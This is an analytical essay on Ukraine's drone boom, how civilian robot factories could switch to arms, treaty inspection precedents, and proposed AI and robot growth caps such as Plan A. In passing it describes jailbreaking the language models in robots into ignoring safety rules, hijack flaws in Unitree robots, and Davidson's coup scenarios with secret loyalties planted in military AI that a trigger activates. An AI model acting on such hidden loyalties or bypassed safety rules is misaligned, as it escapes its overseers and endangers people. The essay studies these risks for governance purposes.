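Ukraine has built a new arms industry largely from civilian parts. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the country was making 10 million drones a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). Sceptics had doubted his first pledge of one million. Most of the drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Ukraine planned to make 8 to 9 million of these in 2026 (UA.News, *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year*, 2026). These figures all come from officials, who have reasons to exaggerate in wartime.

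The defence ministry's purchases are growing quickly too. By October it had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, and had signed contracts for 5.5 times as many, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). The headline overstates the growth, because 3.7 times as many is a rise of 270 per cent, and the ministry counted the drones it bought, not those that factories made. At this rate, deliveries would still double in a little over six months. But people run these factories, and the ministry credits support from foreign partners for much of the growth, so the figures are not evidence that machines are building more machines.

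The use of ground robots has grown even faster. Ukraine's military recorded 31,398 ground-robot missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Better record-keeping may explain part of the rise, because units earn points for each successful mission and can spend them on equipment. The vast majority of missions carry supplies, because Russian drones have made the roads near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles.

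Russia also uses ground robots for supplies, though nobody has a reliable count. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 of them in 2026, but Vivdych (2026) points out in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* that Ukraine's General Staff had counted only 3,213 since 2022. Both figures still suggest that robots have become ordinary military equipment.

A robot that delivers ammunition to a trench is nearly the same machine as one that delivers parcels to a house. A company that makes the parcel robot could switch to the military one almost immediately, without having to convert anything.

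### Chinese and American capacity

China has much more civilian manufacturing capacity that could switch to weapons than the United States. In 2025 the Chinese firms Unitree and AGIBOT each shipped more than 5,000 humanoid robots, while American firms such as Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred at most, according to figures from the research firm Omdia cited in PBS's *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*. Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 34,000 in the United States. In 2023 American naval intelligence estimated that China's shipyards had about 230 times the capacity of America's.

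The United States has relied on a small number of very advanced weapons. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that military operations in 2026 exposed "the insufficient depth of U.S. munitions stocks" and persistent limits on industrial capacity. The Trump administration asked for $53.6 billion to expand drone production, as part of a package it hoped to pass by reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The committee's bill would provide $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, and $47.2 billion for munitions, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The White House budget director, Russell Vought, has since acknowledged that reconciliation is probably no longer an option (Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation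 No Longer A Path*).

UA.News reports that the Pentagon has ordered an additional 1,320 Ukrainian attack drones. At its planned rate for 2026, Ukraine would make that many FPV drones in about an hour and a half.

### Which plants convert easily

The table compares several kinds of weapon with the civilian plants most like the ones that make them.

| Weapon | Nearest civilian plant | What the plant would lack |
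|---|---|---|
| Supply robots | Delivery-robot factories | Almost nothing |
| Small attack drones | Consumer-drone and electronics factories | Explosives, fuses and radios that resist jamming |
| Army trucks and armoured vehicles | Car and truck factories | Armour plate, heavy welding equipment and guns |
| Shells and explosives | Fertiliser and chemical plants | Specialised reactors, blast-proof buildings and filling lines |
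| Advanced missiles | Aircraft and electronics factories | Rocket motors, guidance sensors and test ranges |
| Nuclear warheads | Uranium enrichment and fuel-reprocessing plants | Bomb-grade material and the means to shape it |

Civilian factories can switch more easily to making the machines that carry explosives than to making the explosives themselves. Car and electronics factories already make motors, batteries, cameras and frames, but they don't make TNT. The United States stopped making TNT in 1986. In November 2024 the Army signed a $435 million contract for a new plant in Kentucky, due to be finished in 2028. American production of 155-millimetre artillery shells rose from about 14,000 a month in 2022 to about 40,000 in 2025, well short of the Army's target of 100,000.

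Explosives could limit how many drones an army can use. If Ukraine used 9 million drones a year and each carried a kilogram of explosives, it would need 9,000 tonnes a year. Fertiliser plants could ease this limit, because they make the nitric acid that goes into most explosives. The United States made the opposite switch after the Second World War, when ammonia plants it had built for munitions made fertiliser.

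Nuclear material is the hardest weapons ingredient to get from ordinary industry, since building more robot factories does not produce enriched uranium. Civilian enrichment plants are the exception, because raising uranium to reactor grade takes more than two-thirds of the work needed to reach bomb grade.

These delays come from industries that people run. In an industrial explosion, a country could build a new explosives plant in months, so it would matter less whether it converted an old plant or built a new one. Rocket motors and warheads would still need testing, which takes time no matter how many robots do the building.

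### Why counting weapons would stop working

Most arms treaties limit finished weapons. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990) allowed NATO and the Warsaw Pact 20,000 tanks each between the Atlantic and the Urals, and inspectors could count them. Such a limit works if factories need years to make enough extra tanks to matter.

Suppose two countries each agree to hold at most 10 units of arms, while their civilian output starts at 100 and doubles every year. The table uses the same 40 per cent share and two-month delay as before.

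| Years after signing | Civilian output a year | Arms that could follow within six months | Time to make another 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13 | 5 months |
| 2 | 400 | 53 | 2.8 months |
| 5 | 3,200 | 427 | 2.1 months |

Even if both countries obeyed the treaty exactly, after five years either could make far more in half a year than the agreed 10 units. The last column shows how much warning a rival would have. This warning shrinks towards the two-month delay as output grows, but cannot fall below it. An agreement on convertible capacity would therefore do more good by lengthening the delay than by counting weapons.

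Drones are also hard to count because armies use them up quickly. A country that made 10 million a year would produce more than 800,000 in a month, so an inspector's count would be out of date almost immediately.

### Merchant ships under the Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships and aircraft carriers. They knew that a navy could get round the limits by converting merchant ships into warships, so Article XIV of their treaty banned peacetime preparations for installing weapons on merchant ships for that purpose. The only exception was strengthening decks to carry guns of up to six inches.

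The clause allowed the ships but tried to make converting them slow and the resulting warships weak. The British liner *Rawalpindi* shows the kind of warship a conversion could produce. The navy requisitioned her in August 1939, fitted eight six-inch guns and had her on patrol within about two months. Two German battleships sank her that November.

The clause applied to merchant ships, so Japan avoided it by building a convertible ship for its navy. In 1933 it launched *Taigei*, a submarine support ship designed for later conversion into an aircraft carrier. The navy planned for the conversion to take three months, but it took almost a year when carried out in 1942, which suggests that governments can misjudge how long their own conversions will take.

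A modern version of the Washington treaty's rule on merchant ships could ban weapon mounts, armour fittings and military radios on civilian robots, and bar drone factories from keeping stocks of fuses. Inspectors could check for these, although the Washington treaty gave nobody the power to inspect. The approach would fail for software, because a strengthened deck stays visible but a company could keep a targeting program on a server and install it on every robot in an hour.

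### Inspecting the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best precedent for inspecting ordinary civilian factories. Many chemicals that go into nerve agents and mustard gas also go into pesticides, inks and plastics, so the treaty sorts them by danger. Companies must declare plants that handle more than set amounts of these chemicals. Makers of many other organic chemicals must also declare their plants. Inspectors give between two and five days' notice of most routine visits. Companies can cover equipment or withhold papers to protect trade secrets if they show in another way that they are obeying the treaty.

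Several features of the Chemical Weapons Convention would carry over to a treaty on robots. Governments have accepted foreign inspectors in private factories that have done nothing wrong, and firms have kept their trade secrets. The convention also bans any toxic chemical meant for a prohibited purpose, even if it appears on no list, so the ban covers newly invented poisons. A treaty on robots would need a similar rule because manufacturers would keep designing new kinds.

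Other features of the Chemical Weapons Convention would not carry over to robots. A laboratory can often detect a banned chemical on a swab from a valve, but nothing on a delivery robot shows whether its owner intends to arm it. The convention also bans chemical weapons completely, so a single chemical shell proves a violation, while nearly every army would want to keep some drones.

Inspections are also too infrequent. Inspectors make about 240 industrial visits a year to a list of roughly 5,000 plants, so the average plant is visited about once every 20 years. If the number of plants doubled every year for five years and the number of visits stayed the same, the wait would be more than 600 years. To catch a conversion that takes two months, inspectors would have to visit each important plant more often than every two months or stay there permanently. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range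 missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah, to check what left the gates.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into a bomb and tries to detect a diversion within roughly that time. Its goal is about a month for separated plutonium and a year for low-enriched uranium. Under a similar rule for factories, the most inspectors would go to the plants that could switch to weapons fastest.

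### Robots that need only new orders

The calculation so far covers only what factories would make after switching. General-purpose robots already at work could also switch to military jobs, without any factory changing what it makes. If a country makes 100 robots a year and its fleet doubles every year, it already has about 144. If a tenth of them could switch on the first day, that would add 14 units, more than the converted factories make in six months.

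Attackers could also take control of robots. *UniPwn* documented flaws that let researchers take full control of four Unitree robot models and spread the attack to nearby robots over Bluetooth, according to The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026). Another flaw could have let anyone with the right access key control Unitree's Go1 robot dogs remotely. In early 2026, one person could access cameras, microphones and floor plans on thousands of household robots, reportedly as many as 7,000 (The National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026)). *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) warns that people can also trick the language models in commercial robots into ignoring their safety rules, which could lead a robot to detonate explosives or run into somebody. The paper focuses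 on civilian robots but notes that military uses also deserve attention.

Manufacturers can change a robot's behaviour by sending it new software. A foreign maker could in principle use an update to disable or take over a fleet during a crisis, but blocking updates would leave known security flaws open to other attackers. A government could ask an independent laboratory to examine each update and release it after a few days, or sooner for urgent repairs. That would delay a hostile update without stopping ordinary maintenance, although the laboratory might miss well-hidden instructions.

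### A leader or a company against its own state

A domestic maker has the same power over its robots as a foreign one. Davidson discusses the danger in *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast about people using AI to seize power. Coups have always needed soldiers to join in and senior officers not to resist, but a robot army built to obey one person would not refuse orders. The Moscow coup of August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because an elite unit refused to storm the parliament.

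In Davidson's simplest scenario, a president says that the commander-in-chief should have the robot army's loyalty, adds nominal legal safeguards and dismisses officers who object. Later he orders the robots to surround the government buildings, and AI replaces anyone who goes on strike. Davidson thinks this would violate the principles of the US Constitution but is unsure whether it would be illegal, because lawmakers have never had to consider such an army. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 restricts the use of the Army to enforce the law, but it doesn't specify whom a machine must obey.

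In another of Davidson's scenarios, a company that supplies the military builds a secret loyalty into its robots, which behave normally until somebody triggers it. In another, a small group keeps much stronger AI than anyone else has. Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10 per cent over the next 30 years, compared with perhaps 2 per cent for a coup without AI. Both figures are personal judgements, and the risk would presumably be lower in a country with strong courts and many armed services.

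Davidson wants military AI to obey the law rather than any individual, and to report suspicious orders to several people. He also wants armed forces to divide control of these systems. To test for secret loyalties, one team would try to plant them in the AI and another would try to find them. These rules matter most once robots can replace soldiers completely, because until then a leader still needs people who might refuse orders.

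### Laws on foreign-made robots

In the United States, the strongest current rule comes from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorise most electronic devices before companies can import or sell them. On 28 July 2026 it added foreign-made mobile robots to its list of equipment that threatens national security. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) quotes a government finding that hostile actors could use the robots to spy on Americans or "to remotely commandeer the robots". The FCC can no longer authorise new models of these robots unless the Department of War approves them.

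The rule is broad in some ways. It covers humanoids, robot dogs, and robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers above 4.4 pounds. It applies to robots from allies as well as from China, because a robot counts as foreign unless it is made in the United States and American components account for more than 65 per cent of the cost of its parts. That threshold rises to 75 per cent in 2029 (Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026)). A foreign maker seeking an exemption must present a plan to move production to the United States.

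The rule also leaves gaps. Companies can still sell models that the FCC had already authorised, and those robots can receive software that will "patch vulnerabilities and facilitate compatibility with different operating systems" until at least January 2029. The rule does not affect federal purchases. It excludes fixed industrial arms, which would do much of the work in a converted factory. It also does not directly affect production in China, and an analyst quoted by PBS expects it to make little difference to China's humanoid industry.

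The FCC separately added foreign-made drones to the list in December 2025. It has also proposed stopping further imports of "military-grade" foreign drones that it had previously approved, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

Congress is considering several bills on government use:

- The GUARD Act, which the House passed in July 2026 as part of its annual defence bill, would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries. Chen (2026), in *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*, describes it as a ban on using them, but Cleary Trade Watch reads it as covering purchases only. It exempts robots permanently installed in factories.
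- The U.S. Senate's *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (2026), from the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Chuck Schumer, would stop federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots made by certain foreign companies.
- The Humanoid ROBOT Act of November 2025 would apply a similar ban to federal contractors as well (NTD's *Senators Move to Ban Chinese Robots From Federal Government Use*).

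Negotiators were still working on the final defence bill late in the year, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027 (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026), and any bill not passed by then will lapse.

All three bills concern where a robot comes from, and none would limit what the military or a company could do with humanoids made in America. A 2023 Pentagon directive required human judgement over the use of force by autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon can rewrite it. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems that serve only military purposes, so it could stop covering a civilian robot once an army took it over.

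### Comparing the ways to limit the danger

Governments could restrict exports, inspect plants, divide command over robots, or license the factories and fleets. The table shows what each could do.

| Method | What it would change | Where it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Slow the growth of a rival's output | The rival can already make the machines it needs |
| Plant inspection | Reveal a switch before many weapons exist | There are too many plants, or the robots need no changes |
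| Divided command | Stop one person or company from using a whole fleet | The whole government wants to use it |
| Licensing | Lengthen the delay and record who controls each robot | Factories are abroad, or the government itself breaks the terms |

Export controls have long covered machines that make weapons. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union milling machines, fitted with Norwegian control equipment, that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Western governments learned of the sale only after the machines were working. A self-replicating industry would make such leaks far more serious, because a rival would need only one complete set of machines to start with. Controls would therefore work best before a rival could make everything itself, and on parts that few countries make, such as the precision gears in humanoid joints. Rivals can also restrict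 exports, as China did with drone parts in 2023.

Inspection could still be practical if governments concentrated on explosives, rocket motors and nuclear material instead of watching every robot factory. Far fewer plants produce these, the plants are harder to disguise, and most drones are much less dangerous without explosives. Inspectors would miss supply robots and robots that could hurt people with ordinary tools.

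Licences could require companies to store weapon parts away from robot factories, keep a public record of software updates and get approval before moving large numbers of robots. These conditions would cost little compared with the returns from automated production. They would protect the public from companies more than from the government, because the licensing agency would answer to the same leaders who might want the robots.

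Divided command is the only one of the four aimed directly at a leader's misuse of robots. A robot could refuse any order to use force unless two officials, appointed by different people, signed it. Nuclear forces already use a two-person rule to prevent one officer from launching a weapon alone. The same group must not control both the orders and the software updates, because whoever writes the updates could remove the need for a second signature.

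Congress may have an early chance to write such rules. The Pentagon plans to establish a US Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, by October 2027, although Defense Daily reports that support for it in the defence bill looks tenuous. If Congress authorises the command, it could specify who must approve the use of robots inside the United States before the command has many of them.

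## Agreeing on growth limits between states

A country's permit rules, pollution caps and weapons licences apply only within its borders. If it limits its automated factories, companies can build them in another country, which could leave the first one poorer and more weakly armed than its neighbour. Binder applies this argument to several cases. If one American state bans the robots, the state next door gets the factories. If the whole United States bans them and China does not, China soon has a vastly larger industrial base. If both countries ban them, they still have to stop every other country from importing or developing robots and the AI that runs them. Any country that refused would be far richer within a few years, so countries would always be tempted to refuse.

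A country that reinvests less in automated capacity would quickly fall behind one that reinvests more. In a hypothetical example, two countries each start with 100 units of capacity, which would grow at a continuous rate of 0.80 a year if owners reinvested everything. The first country does this. The second reinvests half and spends the rest on its people, so its capacity grows at 0.40 a year. After two years the first has 495 units and the second has 223. After five years the first has more than seven times as much as the second.

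Spending half of output is a mild form of restraint, since the second country's capacity still grows sevenfold in those five years. A country that banned automated factories altogether would be more than twofold behind after one year and 55-fold behind after five. Slowing down would therefore give governments more time to negotiate than stopping would.

### Testing the argument

Binder writes that an automated economy "could be built almost anywhere". His calculations for other rich countries partly support this, because nearly all gave similar growth rates. But a country would need robots, and AI to run them, before it could start copying anything. China installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to Semafor's *Countries grapple with China’s robotics lead*. India, with a similar population, installed 9,100, about a thirtieth as many.

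Computer chip production is even more concentrated. The few factories that can make advanced AI chips are all in the United States, China or places that depend heavily on one of the two, as Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, warns in its *Memorandum for President Trump on a National Robotics Strategy* that the United States risks depending on China for robots and their components, as it already does for commercial drones. The American and Chinese governments therefore control most of what anyone else would need to start an industrial explosion. That makes an agreement between them more useful than Binder suggests, at least for the first few years.

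Chips are a weaker control on factories than on AI research, however. Industrial robots are among the least compute-intensive robots and humanoids the most, according to *RFI Response Section 232 National Security Investigation of Imports of Robotics* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Binder estimates that one server can replace about 130 workers, so a thousand smuggled servers could replace about 130,000. Precision gears might be a better control, but like chips they would work only until a rival could make its own.

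The profits would be enormous, but governments sometimes refuse profitable technologies. European farmers have grown hardly any genetically modified crops in three decades, although farmers in the Americas have made money from them. Refusing was easy for Europe because the gain was only a modest saving on each harvest. A government that refused fiftyfold growth in five years would face much more pressure to give in. But most of the profits would go to the machines' owners. Hundreds of American communities have banned or paused data centres, which suggests that voters may not care much about other people's profits.

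A country that invests faster will overtake a slower one as long as both keep up their growth rates. It is harder to say how far ahead the faster country could get while its rivals traded with it and copied its machines.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

If every country's output doubled each year, each would keep the same share of the world economy. Under Binder's model, a leader therefore gains only by starting earlier or reinvesting more. Tom Davidson describes a stronger effect in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a piece he calls speculative. He assumes that growth itself speeds up as an economy gets larger, because more output pays for more robots and more AI researchers, which produce still more output. He draws each country's path with the equation

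$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t},$$

where $Y_0$ is a country's output at the start and $k$ is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is $k$ times the country's output at that moment. Suppose one economy starts at 100 and grows at 3 per cent a year, and another starts at 50 and grows at 1.5 per cent. After 30 years the first has reached 1,000 and the second only 91, so a twofold lead has become elevenfold. The equation gives infinite output in the 34th year, so it can only describe part of the path, but the gap has already opened by then.

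Davidson considers trade among other countries one obstacle to this. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries traded freely as one bloc, they would have three-quarters and would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output, as the United States and its allies together already do. Davidson also thinks the United States could reach about 70 per cent alone if AI helped it as much as the Industrial Revolution helped Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold.

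No country can make everything it needs. The most advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output by two-thirds, which would still leave the leader with more than half of world output. If output then doubled every year, it would return to its old level in about 19 months. A leader could also reduce trade gradually, or threaten to end it to get a better deal.

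Davidson takes a third objection much more seriously, which is that followers can copy what leaders had to discover. To prevent this, a leader would have to stop its own companies from selling robots and AI abroad, but he expects them to sell by default. American AI companies would compete to sell advice to, for example, German factories, whose workers would use it to build better robots, and those robots would build the next generation in Germany too. He tentatively concludes that one country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology spreading. He thinks the most likely version is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

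Members of a bloc that shuts out others might fear that some of them would later shut out the rest. If 51 people out of 100 shut out the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson answers that a shared ideology, or promises that AI systems enforce, could hold a bloc together.

His objection about copying applies especially well to physical industry, because anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. The danger of one country outgrowing the world therefore depends on a policy choice, blocking trade, that other states could see and negotiate about. An agreement to keep markets for robots and their parts open might reduce the danger without capping anyone's growth, but it would also spread the weapons capacity faster.

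Resources outside the Earth complicate agreements to limit growth. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the planet, so a country that controlled most of the solar system could have a far larger economy than any other. Davidson thinks space resources would let a leading country make its lead permanent, but would not create the lead unless whoever arrived first could take nearly everything.

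### When a lead becomes permanent

Sytsma's model for RAND examines which leads one economic bloc can keep over another. It tracks the gaps between the two blocs in AI quality, AI use, and computing hardware, and some versions add a gap in other capital. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use produces data that improve the AI, and the income pays for more hardware. Copying and delays in building new capital work against the leader. When these feedback loops widen the gap until the follower can no longer compete, Sytsma calls the result a decisive economic advantage.

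The model has four versions, which vary whether investment adjusts quickly or slowly and whether hardware limits how widely firms can use AI. Nobody knows how strong the feedback loops are, so Sytsma runs thousands of simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The outcomes fall into two regimes. In one, copying and slow investment shrink the lead and the blocs converge. In the other, the loops pass a critical strength and a modest lead grows into extreme dominance. An intelligence explosion is enough to produce the second regime, and reinvestment alone can also produce it.

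A bloc's lead over its rival widens if feedback loops add to it faster than copying erodes it, and narrows if copying is faster. The lead can be measured in doublings, so that a bloc with twice its rival's income is one doubling ahead. If the loops add 30 per cent a year to that lead and copying removes 20 per cent, both compounding continuously, the leader has 6.6 times its rival's income after ten years and about 170 times after 20. If the rates are swapped, the twofold lead shrinks to 1.3-fold after ten years.

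The same example shows why Sytsma finds that early intervention works better. Suppose the trailing bloc can cut the loops from 30 per cent to 10, which makes the lead shrink. If it acts in year 5, when the lead is threefold, the lead falls back to twofold by year 10. If it waits until year 15, when the lead is 22-fold, the lead does not fall back to twofold until year 30.

A growth cap that held both blocs to the same rate would fix the ratio of their sizes, so the signing date would matter as much as the terms. The follower would want to sign while the ratio was small. The leader would prefer to wait if it expected to pull further ahead, unless it feared a danger to both sides, such as losing control of AI.

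The interventions Sytsma simulates are steps the trailing bloc takes by itself, so the results don't show whether a negotiated cap would hold. He also assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and that people can deploy it reliably. His model economy makes only one good, so a shortage of gearboxes or power stations could not slow the leader down.

### Plan A's growth cap

The most detailed proposal for such a deal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and known for its gloomy scenario *AI 2027*. The new plan describes year by year how the United States and China could delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." The group calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction.

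Under the deal, the two governments stop AI software from advancing around 2030 but keep building chips. By the mid-2030s AI matches the best human experts at almost every task, and the governments hold it there while researchers work on making it safe. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, quotes the plan's separate limits on physical industry. The participating countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones that all sides can monitor, and cap production of robots and computing "at ‘only’ 4x annual growth". In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots, about one for every four Americans, and computing equal to 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips.

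Rodriguez and Cox, in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describe a different limit, with nations trading permits for computing to cap growth at one doubling a year. The two limits may apply to different things or to different periods. The fourfold limit covers the production of robots and computing, while one doubling a year is close to the growth of the whole economy in the scenario, where American output rises by a little over 80 per cent a year from 2033. According to a supplement that Davidson quotes, the world's stock of computing grows about fivefold a year until 2033, and then by between a quarter and a full doubling each year until 2040.

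A cap of fourfold growth a year would allow output to double every six months. Humanoid shipments have been growing at almost that pace, so the cap would let the present boom continue. At that rate, the 50,000 or so humanoids expected in 2026 would become about 200 million a year by 2032. The whole economy Binder models would double more slowly than that with existing methods, and at roughly that pace with better ones. A fourfold cap would therefore limit robots in the early rush, when there are few of them, but might have no effect later. A cap of one doubling a year would limit any of Binder's faster economies.

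Regulators issued too many permits after Europe's carbon market opened in 2005, and the price crashed, according to the World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026). They later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47 per cent. In a robot market, a permit price near zero would likewise mean that the cap was not limiting anything. Europe could take years to fix its cap, but rapid robot growth would leave less time. If robot numbers quadrupled every year, three-quarters of all robots would be less than a year old, and a government would find it very hard to withdraw those robots' permits.

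Even with a working cap, the plan's economic model has world output growing about 200-fold during the 2030s, according to a footnote quoted by a reader. If energy use grew in proportion, waste heat alone would warm the planet by more than 2°C before the end of that decade. Output can grow faster than energy use, but a treaty that capped only robots and chips would leave waste heat to another agreement.

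### Who gets the permits

In *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, Buteau writes that each country's government auctions the permits and pays the proceeds to its citizens. The plan's estimated price for a one-robot permit is about $200,000. At that price, 80 million permits would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 for each American. The plan's dividend for 2032 is $45,000, so permit sales could roughly cover it, but only if companies had to buy the permits again each year. If permits were permanent and the number of robots quadrupled to 80 million, the government would sell only 60 million new permits and raise about $35,000 per person.

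Accounts of later payments differ. Alexander gives $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, while *Buying Into the Singularity*, a podcast with Thomas Larson and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, mentions $1 million a year rising to $10 million by 2040. These sums are adjusted for goods becoming far cheaper. Alexander says the dividend rises with the production of computing, but his dividend grows 64-fold between 2033 and 2035, when computing could grow only about tenfold by the scenario's figures. Something else must account for most of the increase.

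States would find it harder to divide the permits among themselves. The reviewer calls the robot cap the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because there is no obvious compromise between China and the United States. The table shows how much the division depends on the rule they choose.

| Rule for sharing permits | China's allowance for every 100 American permits |
|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed in 2024 | 870 |
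| Population | 410 |
| Equal shares for each country | 100 |
| Each country's computing in the 2040 scenario | 57 |
| Each country's computing before the deal | 10 |

The last two rows use the plan's computing figures, as given by Davidson. The United States' share of the world's computing falls from 80 per cent before the deal to 35 per cent by 2040, while China's rises from 8 per cent to 20 per cent. Of the two capped goods, the United States leads in chips and China in robots, so China might accept a tighter limit on robots in return for a larger share of chips. Negotiators would also have to define a robot. The reviewer suggests leaving the robot cap out of the main deal for a year or two, but worries that waiting until 2032 would be too late to soften the employment shock he expects around 2031.

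*AI 2040* deliberately leaves room for hard bargaining. In one scene, governments ban the practices that most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe. A critical essay, also called *AI 2040*, objects that this makes the deal only a way for well-informed states to use force on one another. The objection is weaker for a growth cap than for AI training, since two governments can write down a number of robots in advance.

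### Checking, and punishing a breach

The deal is designed on the assumption that each side will cheat if it can. Auditors would work in the few factories that make AI chips, and the factories could ship only to licensed customers. Both governments would use sales records to trace the chips already in use. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent, according to Astral Codex Ten. These would all go into data centres that the other side could inspect. Alexander, who wrote a small part of the plan, says that the monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop. The project calculates that a country hiding the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

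For robots, the plan relies on the monitored zones. Inspection would be easier than in ordinary industry, since any large automated plant outside a zone would be a violation, whatever it made. But thousands of firms make motors, gears and machine tools, so auditors could not count all of this equipment at a small group of factories.

Under the plan, a country that detected cheating would shut down the other's chips and destroy its data centres. To make this possible, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within reach of Chinese forces, and China would put its own in Canada. American chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States, so either country could shut down the other's chips by stopping the messages. The plan's term for this is mutually assured compute destruction. Chip factories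 and robots would be equally exposed in their zones, so that a cheater could not quickly rebuild what it had lost.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, also by Davidson, doubts that a government would carry out the threat to destroy a cheater's data centres. China would hesitate to destroy American data centres because it would lose its own in return, just as fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks. If it attacked anyway, both countries would lose most of their physical economies. The cheater could also copy its AI models elsewhere before the attack. The deal would be harder to enforce with more members. For example, if Europe put its data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to trust China to punish a European breach.

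Davidson suggests programming reliable AI systems to destroy the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat credible, but a false alarm could destroy two economies. A milder, non-military penalty would suit a robot cap. For example, a country that exceeded its limit by a million robots could lose two million permits the next year.

### The dry tinder objection

Davidson's main worry is that the deal would let computing power build up, making a later intelligence explosion much faster. Plan A holds back AI software while the world's computing grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that ten times as much computing makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks, and in 2040 it would take less than a day.

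He would rather start by banning new chip factories and letting software improve slowly. If that proved unsafe, governments could still switch to building more computing, but they would be very reluctant to destroy factories they had already built. He also worries that the deal would bring China almost level in computing and fully level in algorithms, which would help it win if the race resumed. He accepts that growth through computing has safety advantages and remains sympathetic to the plan overall.

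The reviewer replies that the danger of an intelligence explosion may not come from its speed. If researchers spent the pause learning how to control AI, a fast explosion in 2040 could be safer than a slow one in 2030. Davidson had raised this objection to a draft, and the AI Futures Project made mutual destruction so central partly to answer it.

The risk of collapse is a weaker objection to a cap on factories than to Plan A. Plan A deliberately builds up computing, so its collapse could leave the world in a more dangerous position than it would otherwise have been in. A growth cap only slows a build-up of robots that would have happened anyway. But the robots would make a collapse worse in one way, because they could replace destroyed chip factories within months.

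*AI 2040 Plan A* puts the chance that governments adopt the plan, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if they do. In an interview with Lawfare, he responds to Davidson's criticism and explains why he has changed his estimate of the odds of adoption. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* lists the collapse of the first treaty first among seven things that could go wrong.

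### A hidden factory site

Suppose a country signs a growth cap and keeps a secret site with 1 per cent as much capacity as the declared industry. The site has to double about 6.6 times more than the declared industry to catch up, since $2^{6.6}$ is roughly 100. If the site doubles every $d$ years and the declared industry every $D$ years, a site that starts with a fraction $f$ of declared capacity catches up after

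$$t = \frac{\log_2(1/f)}{1/d - 1/D}$$

years. The table gives the result for several limits.

| Declared capacity | Site doubles yearly | Every nine months | Every six months | Every three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 6.6 years | 5.0 years | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |
| Doubles every two years | 13 years | 8.0 years | 4.4 years | 1.9 years |
| Doubles every year | Never | 20 years | 6.6 years | 2.2 years |
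| Doubles every six months | Never | Never | Never | 3.3 years |

A tighter limit on the countries that comply makes it easier for a country that cheats to overtake them in secret. This is the best argument for a cap that allows fast growth instead of a complete stop. Rodriguez and Cox report the same reasoning about AI, that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects.

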